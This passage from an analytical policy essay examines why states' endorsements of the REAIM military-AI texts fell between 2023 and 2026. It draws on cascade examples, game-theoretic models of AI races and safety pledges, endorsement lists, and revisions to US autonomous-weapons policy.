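| C | 15% | 6 | 50% |
| D | 12% | 8 | 70% |
| E | 8% | 10.5 | 95% |

At the start all five states restrain themselves. U is zero, so each needs a benefit of only 1, and each has more than that. Then a new government in A sees little value in restraint, and A's r falls from 2 to 0.5. That is below 1, so A gives up its restraint even though the others have kept theirs. The next table shows how the others respond. It also shows two variations, one in which E changes its view instead of A, and one in which A changes its view but e is only 2.

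| Who leaves first | Share now unrestrained | Benefit needed to stay | What the remaining states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with e = 10 | 35% | 4.5 | B (3) leaves; C, D and E stay |
| | 65% | 7.5 | C (6) leaves; D and E stay |
| | 80% | 9.0 | D (8) leaves; E stays |
| | 92% | 10.2 | E (10.5) stays |
| E, with e = 10 | 8% | 1.8 | A (2), B, C and D all stay |
| A, with e = 2 | 35% | 1.7 | B (3), C, D and E all stay |

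In the worst case, A's change of government leads four states with 92 percent of the capability to abandon restraint, even though three of them value it as much as they did before. C would have stayed if only A or only B had left, but it leaves because both did.

The effect of a state's exit depends on its size relative to the thresholds of those who remain. E can leave without causing other exits because its 8 percent is below A's 10 percent threshold. D is only slightly bigger, at 12 percent, but if it left first, A would follow, then B, then C. Because A's threshold is so low, the exit of any state with more than 10 percent is dangerous. If A's benefit from restraint rose to 5, its threshold would rise to 40 percent. B, C or D could then each leave without causing other exits. Only the strongest state, A, could still undo the others' restraint, because B, C and D would leave if it did.

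The exposure cost, e, has a similar all-or-nothing effect. In the original example, nobody follows A if e is below about 5.7, and only B follows if e is between 5.7 and 7.7. At 8.75 the chain reaches D, and above about 10.3 E follows too.

The effect of an exit also depends on when it happens. C's 15 percent makes D leave only because A and B have already left. One state in the middle that stays can therefore stop further exits. If C's benefit from restraint were 7.5 instead of 6, C would stay after A and B had left, and so would D and E. Granovetter's riot model describes the same process with people joining instead of leaving, and there too one changed threshold can determine what everyone further along the chain does.

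The damage is also hard to repair. Suppose that A's next government values restraint at 2 again. A still won't return, because B, C and D now hold 57 percent between them and A would need a benefit of 6.7. The four states will return only if they all do so at once. Schelling describes people trapped in this way, each waiting for the others to switch first. This suggests that preventing an exit is easier than reversing one, and that a middle power trying to rebuild an agreement would do better to organise a simultaneous return than to recruit states one by one.

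The example is simplified. Its states respond only to exits that have already happened, while real governments try to anticipate them, so B might leave as soon as it heard that A was holding an election. Restraint in the example is all or nothing, whereas in formal models of technology races each rival chooses its level of safety. The example is also about conduct, while the REAIM lists record endorsements. A state can endorse a text and still race, or refuse to endorse it and still test its weapons carefully.

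The most doubtful simplification is that every unrestrained state counts equally as a threat. When Brekelmans told Reuters that "Russia and China are moving very fast", he did not name the United States, a Dutch ally. Suppose that C, D and E are allies of A and worry only about B. When A leaves, B still follows, because an unrestrained rival now holds 35 percent of capability. But the allies face only B's 30 percent. They need a benefit of 4 to stay, and all three have it, so the cascade ends there. On this reasoning, an American exit would harm European restraint mainly through its effect on China or Russia.

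### Promises that ask little

The exposure cost can be high only if keeping a promise requires a state to give something up. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a reason to think that most international promises do not require this, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars they call the managerial school, who had observed that states generally keep their treaties although hardly anybody enforces them. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or social and economic upheaval.

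Downs and colleagues accept that governments usually comply with their treaties, but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments may comply with their treaties because they agree only to treaties that they would comply with anyway.

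The depth of an agreement is how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. Downs and colleagues show why deeper agreements are harder to enforce, using a model of two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 percent and value the next period's payoffs at 95 percent of the current period's. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side threatens to respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. The deepest cut that any threat can support, even a threat of high tariffs forever, is about 37 percent.

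Their examples from arms control fit the argument fairly well. The interim agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga exceeded the limit of 33,000 tons by nearly 3,000, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 percent larger than announced. The Americans failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics limited their response to those they knew about or suspected. In the terms of the repeated game, L was long, and the punishment often didn't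 come even after L rounds.

Some later agreements between the same two powers are hard to reconcile with this argument. They had no provisions for enforcement, yet they removed all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only by comparison with what the Soviet Union would have done, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. This reply works for the warhead cuts but is less convincing for the missiles, because the two governments agreed to remove them in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

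Applied to REAIM, the argument implies that endorsers will rarely breach the Pathways, but their compliance won't show that they would keep a stricter promise. The text also requires so little that its exposure cost should be nearer to 2 than to 10, and in the example no other state followed A when e was 2.

### When restraint pays for itself

The explanation so far depends on restraint being a sacrifice that is worth making only if others make it too. That is questionable for some of the measures the REAIM texts recommend. An army tests its software because it wants software that works, so a rival's failure to test is no reason for it to stop.

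Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, emphasizes that militaries want weapons they can trust and forces they can control. He regards thorough testing as a long-run strength, even where it is an obstacle in the short run. He cites the National Security Commission on AI, an official American body, which expected in 2021 that Russia and China would test their systems less rigorously than the United States. The commission still recommended that the United States do more testing and work with allies on common standards.

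This objection can affect the formula in two ways. If testing is useful whatever rivals do, r is higher, and a state with a high r can stay committed even when rivals have a lot of unrestrained capability. If testing becomes more useful when rivals neglect it, for instance because a reliable force can exploit the breakdowns of an unreliable one, e is negative. With e at −1 in the example, the others need a benefit of only 0.65 to stay after A leaves, which is less than they needed before, so A's exit strengthens their restraint.

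But militaries do skip tests that would have served them. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which a promise from Beijing or Moscow would not have moved. The case shows that a military's own interest does not guarantee careful testing, and that a military can cut corners without pressure from a rival.

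The perceived exposure cost matters more than the true one, since governments act on what they believe. According to Scharre, senior American defence officials have sometimes described safety and ethics as a burden that their adversaries don't carry. A government that thinks this way will behave as if e were 10 even if it is close to zero, and it may set off the cascade by mistake. For the same reason, Scharre advises states not to talk of an "AI arms race". By his estimate there wasn't one, since AI research accounted for about 0.7 percent of the American defence budget in 2020.

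The objection is much weaker for human control over the use of force. An army that waits for an officer's judgement may lose to one that doesn't, even if the faster army's decisions are worse. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, raised this problem in 2016 and asked how the United States would respond. Scharre calls it a classic security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they take similar steps. Keeping a person in the decision could leave a state much more exposed, and the exposure would grow as combat speeds up.

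A single value of e for "military AI" therefore makes little sense. A state might keep its testing rules even after every rival had abandoned theirs, but give up human approval of individual strikes within weeks of facing an enemy that had done so.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of relations between states, and that theorists should study how states enforce agreements when there is no authority above them. That is a fair criticism of the single-round games, in which states cannot respond to each other's choices. The repeated game and the cascade partly meet it because they let states respond, but their results are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume, and for military AI those are guesses.

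## What do formal models of technology races predict?

The cascade example treated restraint as all or nothing, but real programmes cut corners by degrees, for instance by shortening a series of tests. Several formal models predict how much safety rivals will give up when each chooses its own level. Most concern a race to build very powerful AI or some other dangerous technology, so their results don't carry over directly to targeting software.

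### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has shaped much of the later work. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

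A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity level, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ, the weight of skill, is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

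se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When two teams each consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (n = 2, e = 1) and their capabilities range from 0 to 1 (μ = 1), both choose a safety level of s = 0.5. Half of their races end in disaster, and each team's average payoff is 0.25, where a safe win is worth 1. If both chose full safety (s = 1), each would average 0.5, but either could then do better by cutting safety slightly, because the gain from a higher chance of winning would be twice the loss from the added risk of disaster.

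Knowledge changes the calculation. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, since it would otherwise lose. If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and the leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity, e | Weight of skill, μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
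|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, two teams cause a disaster 3 percent of the time and five teams only 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take large risks and five teams are seldom all weak.

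In this model, ignorance of capability is the safest condition in every row, but summits can still recommend exchanging other information. The REAIM Pathways proposes sharing information about national policies and oversight, and a state can describe its testing rules without revealing how good its targeting software is.

The model's weakest assumption for military AI is that precautions only slow a team down. If Scharre is right that testing also makes weapons work better, some precautions raise c as well as s, and a team would take them without any promise from its rivals.

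### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn about a technology in three steps. In each period, each state has some chance of moving up a step and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait, and how capable a version to deploy. The most capable version a state can build is the most likely to win and to cause a disaster. A weaker version that the state understands better is safer, and a state that has reached the third step can deploy without risk. If a disaster occurs, both states get −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is below 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

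*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous through risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity seems less dangerous. In its example with low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts a step ahead. If the strongest version carries a 25 percent chance of disaster per use, neither state uses it, and the model gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4 percent. If engineers reduce the 25 percent to 15, both states deploy their strongest versions at once, and the overall chance rises to about 16 percent. Further improvements do reduce the overall chance, because both states are already using the dangerous version.

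Stafford and colleagues suggest that partial advances in the safety of fully autonomous weapons could persuade governments to field weapons they had held back for fear of mistakes. They don't conclude that safety research is harmful, because where enmity is high, states may already be willing to use the riskiest version, and making it safer then reduces the danger.

In the model, a laggard that is far behind or not very hostile waits until it has caught up. A hostile laggard with fairly good technology cuts corners because it has no chance of winning otherwise. Unexpectedly, such a race becomes safer if the laggard draws level, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

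An experiment offers limited support for the idea that having rivals and falling behind lead to risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The player further ahead at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices added to the risk that a winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

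The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum was 90 percent and when it was 60, although they had predicted safer play at 90. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. When players were level, someone who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe.

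The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of playing Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect. The game also paid two Unsafe players twice as much per round as two Safe players, which favored racing.

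*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that a single successful deployment wins the competition. Of its assumptions, this one fits military AI worst, because better drone-recognition software may give an army an advantage for a few weeks, until its enemy adapts.

### Pledges with penalties

None of these race models includes a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds one, using evolutionary game theory. In such models, players copy those who are doing better, and researchers study which strategies spread through the population.

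In one model, players race in pairs for a large prize. Playing safe slightly lowers a player's payoff and moves them at speed 1. Playing unsafe avoids that loss and moves them at a higher speed v, but they lose everything with probability p. Suppose v is 1.5. When p is below 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent, players do better on average if both play unsafe, ignoring any harm to outsiders. When p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent, safe play spreads on its own. Between 33 and 78 percent, both players would do better if both played safe, but unsafe play spreads.

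Han and colleagues then allow the players to pledge safety before they start. A pledge takes effect only if both players make it, and a player who breaks it loses speed, either because the partner retaliates or because an outside institution steps in. In much of the middle zone, the winning strategy is to pledge, play safe with anyone who also pledges, race against anyone who doesn't, and punish anyone who breaks the pledge. Refusing to pledge brings no advantage there, because a refuser never meets an opponent who plays safe. When the risk is low, open refusal spreads instead.

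Pledges become unreliable when punishing a cheater also sets back the punisher. If punishment slows both equally, some players pledge and then race anyway. The model also assumes that players always notice when a partner cheats, which is its weakest assumption for something as easy to conceal as software. Its players are interchangeable, so it doesn't cover a cheater too powerful to punish. The REAIM texts are unconditional and carry no penalties, so they lack both of the features that make pledges work in the model.

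### Is racing always the best reply?

Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions about whether states could restrain themselves at all. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to govern than any earlier arms control case, and that it has the same structure as the competition between firms that keeps working hours long. Its players are laboratories, companies and states, and each either restrains itself or accelerates. Dasdan sets out five conditions:

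1. Many actors decide independently.
2. Each one's acceleration harms the others.
3. Accelerating pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration.
5. Nobody can enforce an agreement.

If all five conditions hold, the only stable outcome is that everyone accelerates. The proof is short because the third condition, which game theorists call dominance, implies most of the conclusion.

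Dasdan supports the analogy with arms control by comparing AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points, some of them persuasive. Nuclear programmes need enrichment plants and materials that inspectors can detect, whereas software is easy to copy and conceal. A company and an army can use the same AI model, so a government that gives up the military use may also lose commercially.

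Dasdan's numerical "Tragedy Index" is much less persuasive. He rates each of five conditions from 10 to 10,000 and takes the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product. AI more capable than any human scores 3,981, the nuclear standoff 1,000 and Schelling's hockey helmets 16. The paper's summary describes the gap between AI and nuclear weapons as "orders-of-magnitude", but 3,981 is only about four times 1,000. Dasdan scores today's AI competition at about 1,000, roughly the same as nuclear weapons, though his formula gives nearly 1,600.

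His main test case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. The war shows how fast enemies match each other, but it isn't an example of a promise failing, because most of those drones had remote pilots and no agreement had limited them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, would pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. It doesn't assume that racing is always a state's best choice. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the system. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C,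 which may be larger than 1.

Their formulas show how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. The figures below assume a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little uncertainty about the technology. A clear lead means the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| The state pauses … | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner with a clear lead | Laggard facing that lead |
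|---|---|---|---|
| if its rival pauses | C above 1.6 | any C | C above 3.6 |
| even if its rival races | C above 8.9 | C above 1.4 | C above 16.4 |

Two evenly matched states each race whatever the other does when C is 1, as Dasdan assumes. When C is 5, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

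The papers therefore disagree about whether racing is a dominant strategy because they differ on how heavily governments weigh a catastrophe when they decide. Dasdan argues that everyone would be better off with restraint because racing could end in human extinction. If each government gave that danger full weight in its own choice, C would be high and racing would no longer be the best reply to a rival's restraint. But he says governments treat falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as distant and only possible.

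Roussel and colleagues reply that governments' fear of catastrophe is growing. They cite warnings from AI researchers, opinion polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These show concern, but none of the 28 countries gave up a capability by signing. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their least realistic assumption is that a state that pauses runs no risk and can still win the race, which makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium would be.

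In the model, ordinary military AI creates incentives both to race and to pause. When targeting software fails, the victims are often civilians near the target and not the state that fielded it, so C is small, which favors racing. But W is usually small too, which favors pausing. When W is below about 0.39 and two states are evenly matched, a state whose rival has paused does better to pause as well, whatever the value of C, because a 15 percent chance of spoiling its own prize is enough to deter it from racing. The model therefore predicts the least restraint for systems that could decide a war and whose failures mostly harm other people.

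### Does dropping the rules bring security?

Some governments act as if the winner's advantage were large and safety rules were the main obstacle to getting it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He cites US Vice President J.D. Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Abiri disputes three premises that a race model would need to recommend deregulation, though the article has no equations.

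The belief assumes that a lead lasts, but Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. It also assumes that rules slow innovation, but companies report that well-designed rules can speed up their work. Finally, it assumes that speed brings security, but weaker safeguards also help hostile states spread disinformation and small groups make biological weapons.

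The point about short leads is the strongest, because short leads lower W and with it the reason to race. But if capabilities spread quickly, laggards become capable quickly, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a hostile and capable laggard is the one that cuts corners. A lead of a few months might also be enough in a war. The evidence on innovation is indirect, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and a car maker adapting to emission limits isn't under military attack.

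### When a leader leaves and when a laggard leaves

In Roussel and colleagues' model, laggards are more tempted to leave, but a leader's exit is far more damaging. In the race with a clear lead, if C is between 3.6 and 16.4, the laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses and races if the frontrunner races. The laggard's exit could change the frontrunner's choice only if C were below 1.4, and at that level the laggard would never have paused.

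A close runner-up can make a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so the leader takes fewer precautions as the runner-up catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a leader may deploy a riskier version to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. If the United States and China are about equal, either one's exit would lead the other to abandon its restraint for any C between 1.6 and 8.9.

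*The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models one possible remedy, a pact that gives the laggard a reason to stay. The laggard gives up one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

None of these models is fitted to data on military AI. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys about advanced AI in general, Dasdan assigned his ratings himself, and the other numbers are illustrative. The models also leave out states that aren't racing, such as most of REAIM's endorsers. They describe how the United States and China might react to each other, but not why Poland or Kuwait would endorse a text in 2023 and decline one in 2026.

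## Did rivalry cause the loss of support, or did something else?

Rwanda, El Salvador and Mongolia endorsed REAIM's 2023 text but not its 2026 one, and it is very unlikely that any of them feared losing a race for better targeting software. Observers of the A Coruña summit have suggested other reasons for the shorter list of endorsements, including strained relations with Washington and the document's wording.

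Along with the change in the number of endorsers, the wording on human control and nuclear weapons became weaker, and some governments began to loosen their own rules on autonomous weapons or to talk about doing so. These changes could have separate causes.

### The competing explanations

Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, pointed to states' fear of falling behind their adversaries, and Tsagas agrees in The Conversation. If they are right, the states most exposed to a hostile neighbour should have dropped out first, and fewer states should have endorsed in 2024, when China declined to.

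Several delegates gave Reuters another reason, according to The Straits Times. Tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of those relations, had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that a government unsure where it will stand with Washington, or to a lesser extent with Beijing, finds it hard to back principles that either might oppose. If so, the states that depend most on American protection would be expected to have held back.

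Yasmin Afina, who advised on the summit process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. If that was the main obstacle, we would expect states to reject demanding texts and accept vague ones, regardless of which other states endorse them.

The American government may also oppose international rules on AI in general. Tsagas notes that the United States and Russia both opposed two UN resolutions in 2025 that called for more scrutiny of military AI, though neither resolution could have bound them. Such opposition would directly explain the American absence, but the departure of the 23 other states that left the list after 2023 would need another explanation.

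In their RSIS commentary, Harjani and Liu describe as misleading some observers' view that diplomatic effort moved to the UN General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. They give more weight to the summit's postponement, during which governments lost some momentum, and to worsening relations between the great powers. In the weeks before the A Coruña summit, Europeans worried that the United States might annex Greenland. If lost momentum was the cause, support should have fallen among all kinds of states.

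### What the lists show

China's refusal in 2024 is the best available test of whether the fear of falling behind caused the loss of support, because one leading state left while the other stayed. The number of endorsing states still rose from 57 to 61, so nothing like the cascade in the five-state example happened, at least on paper. The United States was still endorsing texts and recruiting other states in 2024, but it had stopped both by 2026.

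The exposed states split in 2026. Ukraine endorsed the Pathways while at war with Russia. South Korea and Japan also endorsed it, as did the Philippines, which has a maritime dispute with China and had not endorsed the 2023 text. Armenia endorsed both texts, while Azerbaijan, which has fought several wars with Armenia, endorsed the 2023 text but not the Pathways.

Within NATO the pattern is closer to what Brekelmans would expect. All six European members that border Russia endorsed the 2023 text, but four of them (Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) did not endorse the 2026 one. Leaving aside the United States, 22 other members endorsed in 2023, and only three of those did not endorse in 2026. Without the names of the 2024 endorsers, it is not clear when Poland and the Baltic states left. If they had already declined to endorse in Seoul, the American exit cannot be the reason.

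Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania often act together, so they are closer to one case than to four. Their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025 because of growing threats to NATO states that border Russia and Belarus, as Liang (2025) reported in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. Finland also left the treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and then endorsed the Pathways within a year. The Finnish government feared Russia in both decisions, but the treaty banned a weapon it wanted, while the Pathways banned nothing. Fear of Russia alone therefore doesn't make a state refuse a text as undemanding as the Pathways, although it may have been the deciding factor for Poland.

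Dependence on Washington is no better at predicting which states dropped out. Poland and the Baltic states fit, as do Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar, which host American forces. But Japan, Germany and South Korea, which also host large American garrisons, endorsed the Pathways. So did Denmark, although the dispute over Greenland gave it particular reason to be careful about its relations with Washington. These exceptions can hardly refute the explanation, because doubt about an ally can make one government cautious and lead another to look for new partners. The best evidence for it is what the delegates said, but Reuters did not identify them, and they were describing only "some countries".

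Late endorsements are weak evidence against both explanations. By the evening of 5 February 2026, every government knew that the United States and China had opted out, yet the list then grew from 35 names to the 45 that the Spanish Foreign Ministry published. If the absence of the leading states were deterring others, it should have deterred these late endorsers too. But some of them may have decided earlier and only been waiting for approval from their capitals.

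The American-led Political Declaration is a counterexample to Afina's explanation. Its wording is firmer than that of the Pathways, yet it won nearly as many endorsers as the vaguer Call to Action. Concrete wording is evidently no great obstacle when a powerful sponsor asks for support, but it may matter more to small states without one. Keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and appointing a responsible AI officer all add to a defence ministry's work. A ministry with few staff and no AI-enabled weapons may not want to endorse such measures, even if states are only invited to adopt them. That would explain the choices of Rwanda or El Salvador better than a fear of rivals does, but it is a guess about their motives.

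Harjani and Liu argue against the explanation that states shifted their effort to the UN. Their argument is sound for the sponsors, who clearly wanted both forums, but it doesn't show whether other ministries did, and a small one might still prefer to follow a single process. A better objection to that explanation is that endorsing the Pathways took almost no effort, so a state busy at the UN had no need to give up REAIM. The United States did not shift its effort to the UN either, since it also opposed the resolutions there.

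Lower turnout accounts for part of the fall. At Seoul's rate of endorsement, 54 of the 85 countries in A Coruña would have endorsed. Turnout could explain about 7 of the 26 names missing on the closing day, or 7 of the 16 missing from Spain's later list. If the count of 85 includes international organisations, turnout explains more. This supports Harjani and Liu on lost momentum, though some governments may have stayed away because they did not intend to endorse anything.

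The numbers are consistent with a simple explanation for 2026, that no leading state was asking others to endorse and governments with little at stake did not bother. Fear of rivals may explain why a handful of states in eastern Europe did not endorse.

### Why the leading states stayed out

The United States endorsed the Call to Action and the Blueprint under President Biden but declined the Pathways under President Trump. Both administrations worried about Chinese military AI, so the timing suggests that the change of government caused the loss of support. In the five-state example, too, the first state to leave did so under a new government that valued restraint less.

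Rivalry is still part of that government's reasoning. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors had used the technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI governance that threatens American security, and told the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. The memorandum contains no plan for common rules. The government regards other countries' AI rules as a possible threat, which goes further than objecting to one document.

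Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an argument by Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, that Washington wants to protect its technological lead and its freedom to deploy military AI, and prefers to write rules with a small group of allies, where China has no say. If he is right, we would expect the United States to have kept promoting its own Political Declaration, which China never joined. But Horowitz and Kahn describe the capacity-building under the Declaration as work "previously done" and suggest that REAIM take it over. They also report that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to the REAIM summit in Spain than to the one in South Korea.

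China did not explain its refusal in its official statement from the summit, and very little of the statement conflicts with the Pathways. Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, urged all countries to keep weapons under human control and to give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. He wanted the UN to help build rules by broad consensus, and said that China would not enter an AI arms race and would keep its policy transparent.

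Jin gives several reasons on China's behalf: phrases such as "responsible use" are vague, the rules might lock in the advantage of the states that moved first, and China needs room to develop its own systems while it catches up. Neither leading state could verify what the other was doing, so each worried that the other would cheat. Jin, like Brekelmans, calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile. The objection to vagueness is the opposite of the complaint that Afina heard from other states, and China had endorsed the even vaguer Call to Action in 2023. The wish to catch up more plausibly explains a change of mind, because a state that expects to catch up soon has more to lose from a freeze, but the Pathways would not have frozen anything. Jin's article is also journalism from a Communist Party newspaper, so it is better evidence of the case made to Chinese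 readers than of what officials in Beijing decided.

Evidence about Chinese practice is even scarcer. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders cannot compare Li's promise of human control with the rules that Chinese officers follow.

Russia has never endorsed a REAIM text, so its absence cannot explain a drop in support between 2024 and 2026. Its absence may matter more for what other states' armies do. Russia reportedly uses Lancet attack drones that can find targets by themselves, but it is unclear how much a person is involved in the final decision, according to *Βρετανία* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on the Financial Times.

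### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012 as the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that people can still apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force and that senior officials review the systems. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the procedures should ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow an operator to stop them, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

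Pentagon officials describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department maintains that a human "has always been in the loop". The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser, since an officer might exercise that judgment hours earlier, when launching the weapon. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. "Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon could therefore loosen its practice considerably without changing the directive.

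Hegseth began pushing for faster adoption of AI before the summit in A Coruña. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which Liang takes to mean that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. A month later the United States declined to endorse the Pathways. Because this push came first, other states' reluctance in A Coruña cannot have caused it.

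In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to hit. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished document, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the drafters expect a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. They also write that the speed of warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. This is the closest example of the exposure cost mechanism in the 2026 record, because the drafters give rivals' progress as a reason to take people out of the decision.

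It is still a forecast. The same document contains warnings against relying on AI output without human oversight and more material on protecting civilians than before. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The drafters also called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but did not write any.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether the written rule will become looser. The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for commanders who remain accountable. Gallego worried that the short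 deadline would leave too little time to analyse the risks, including that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians.

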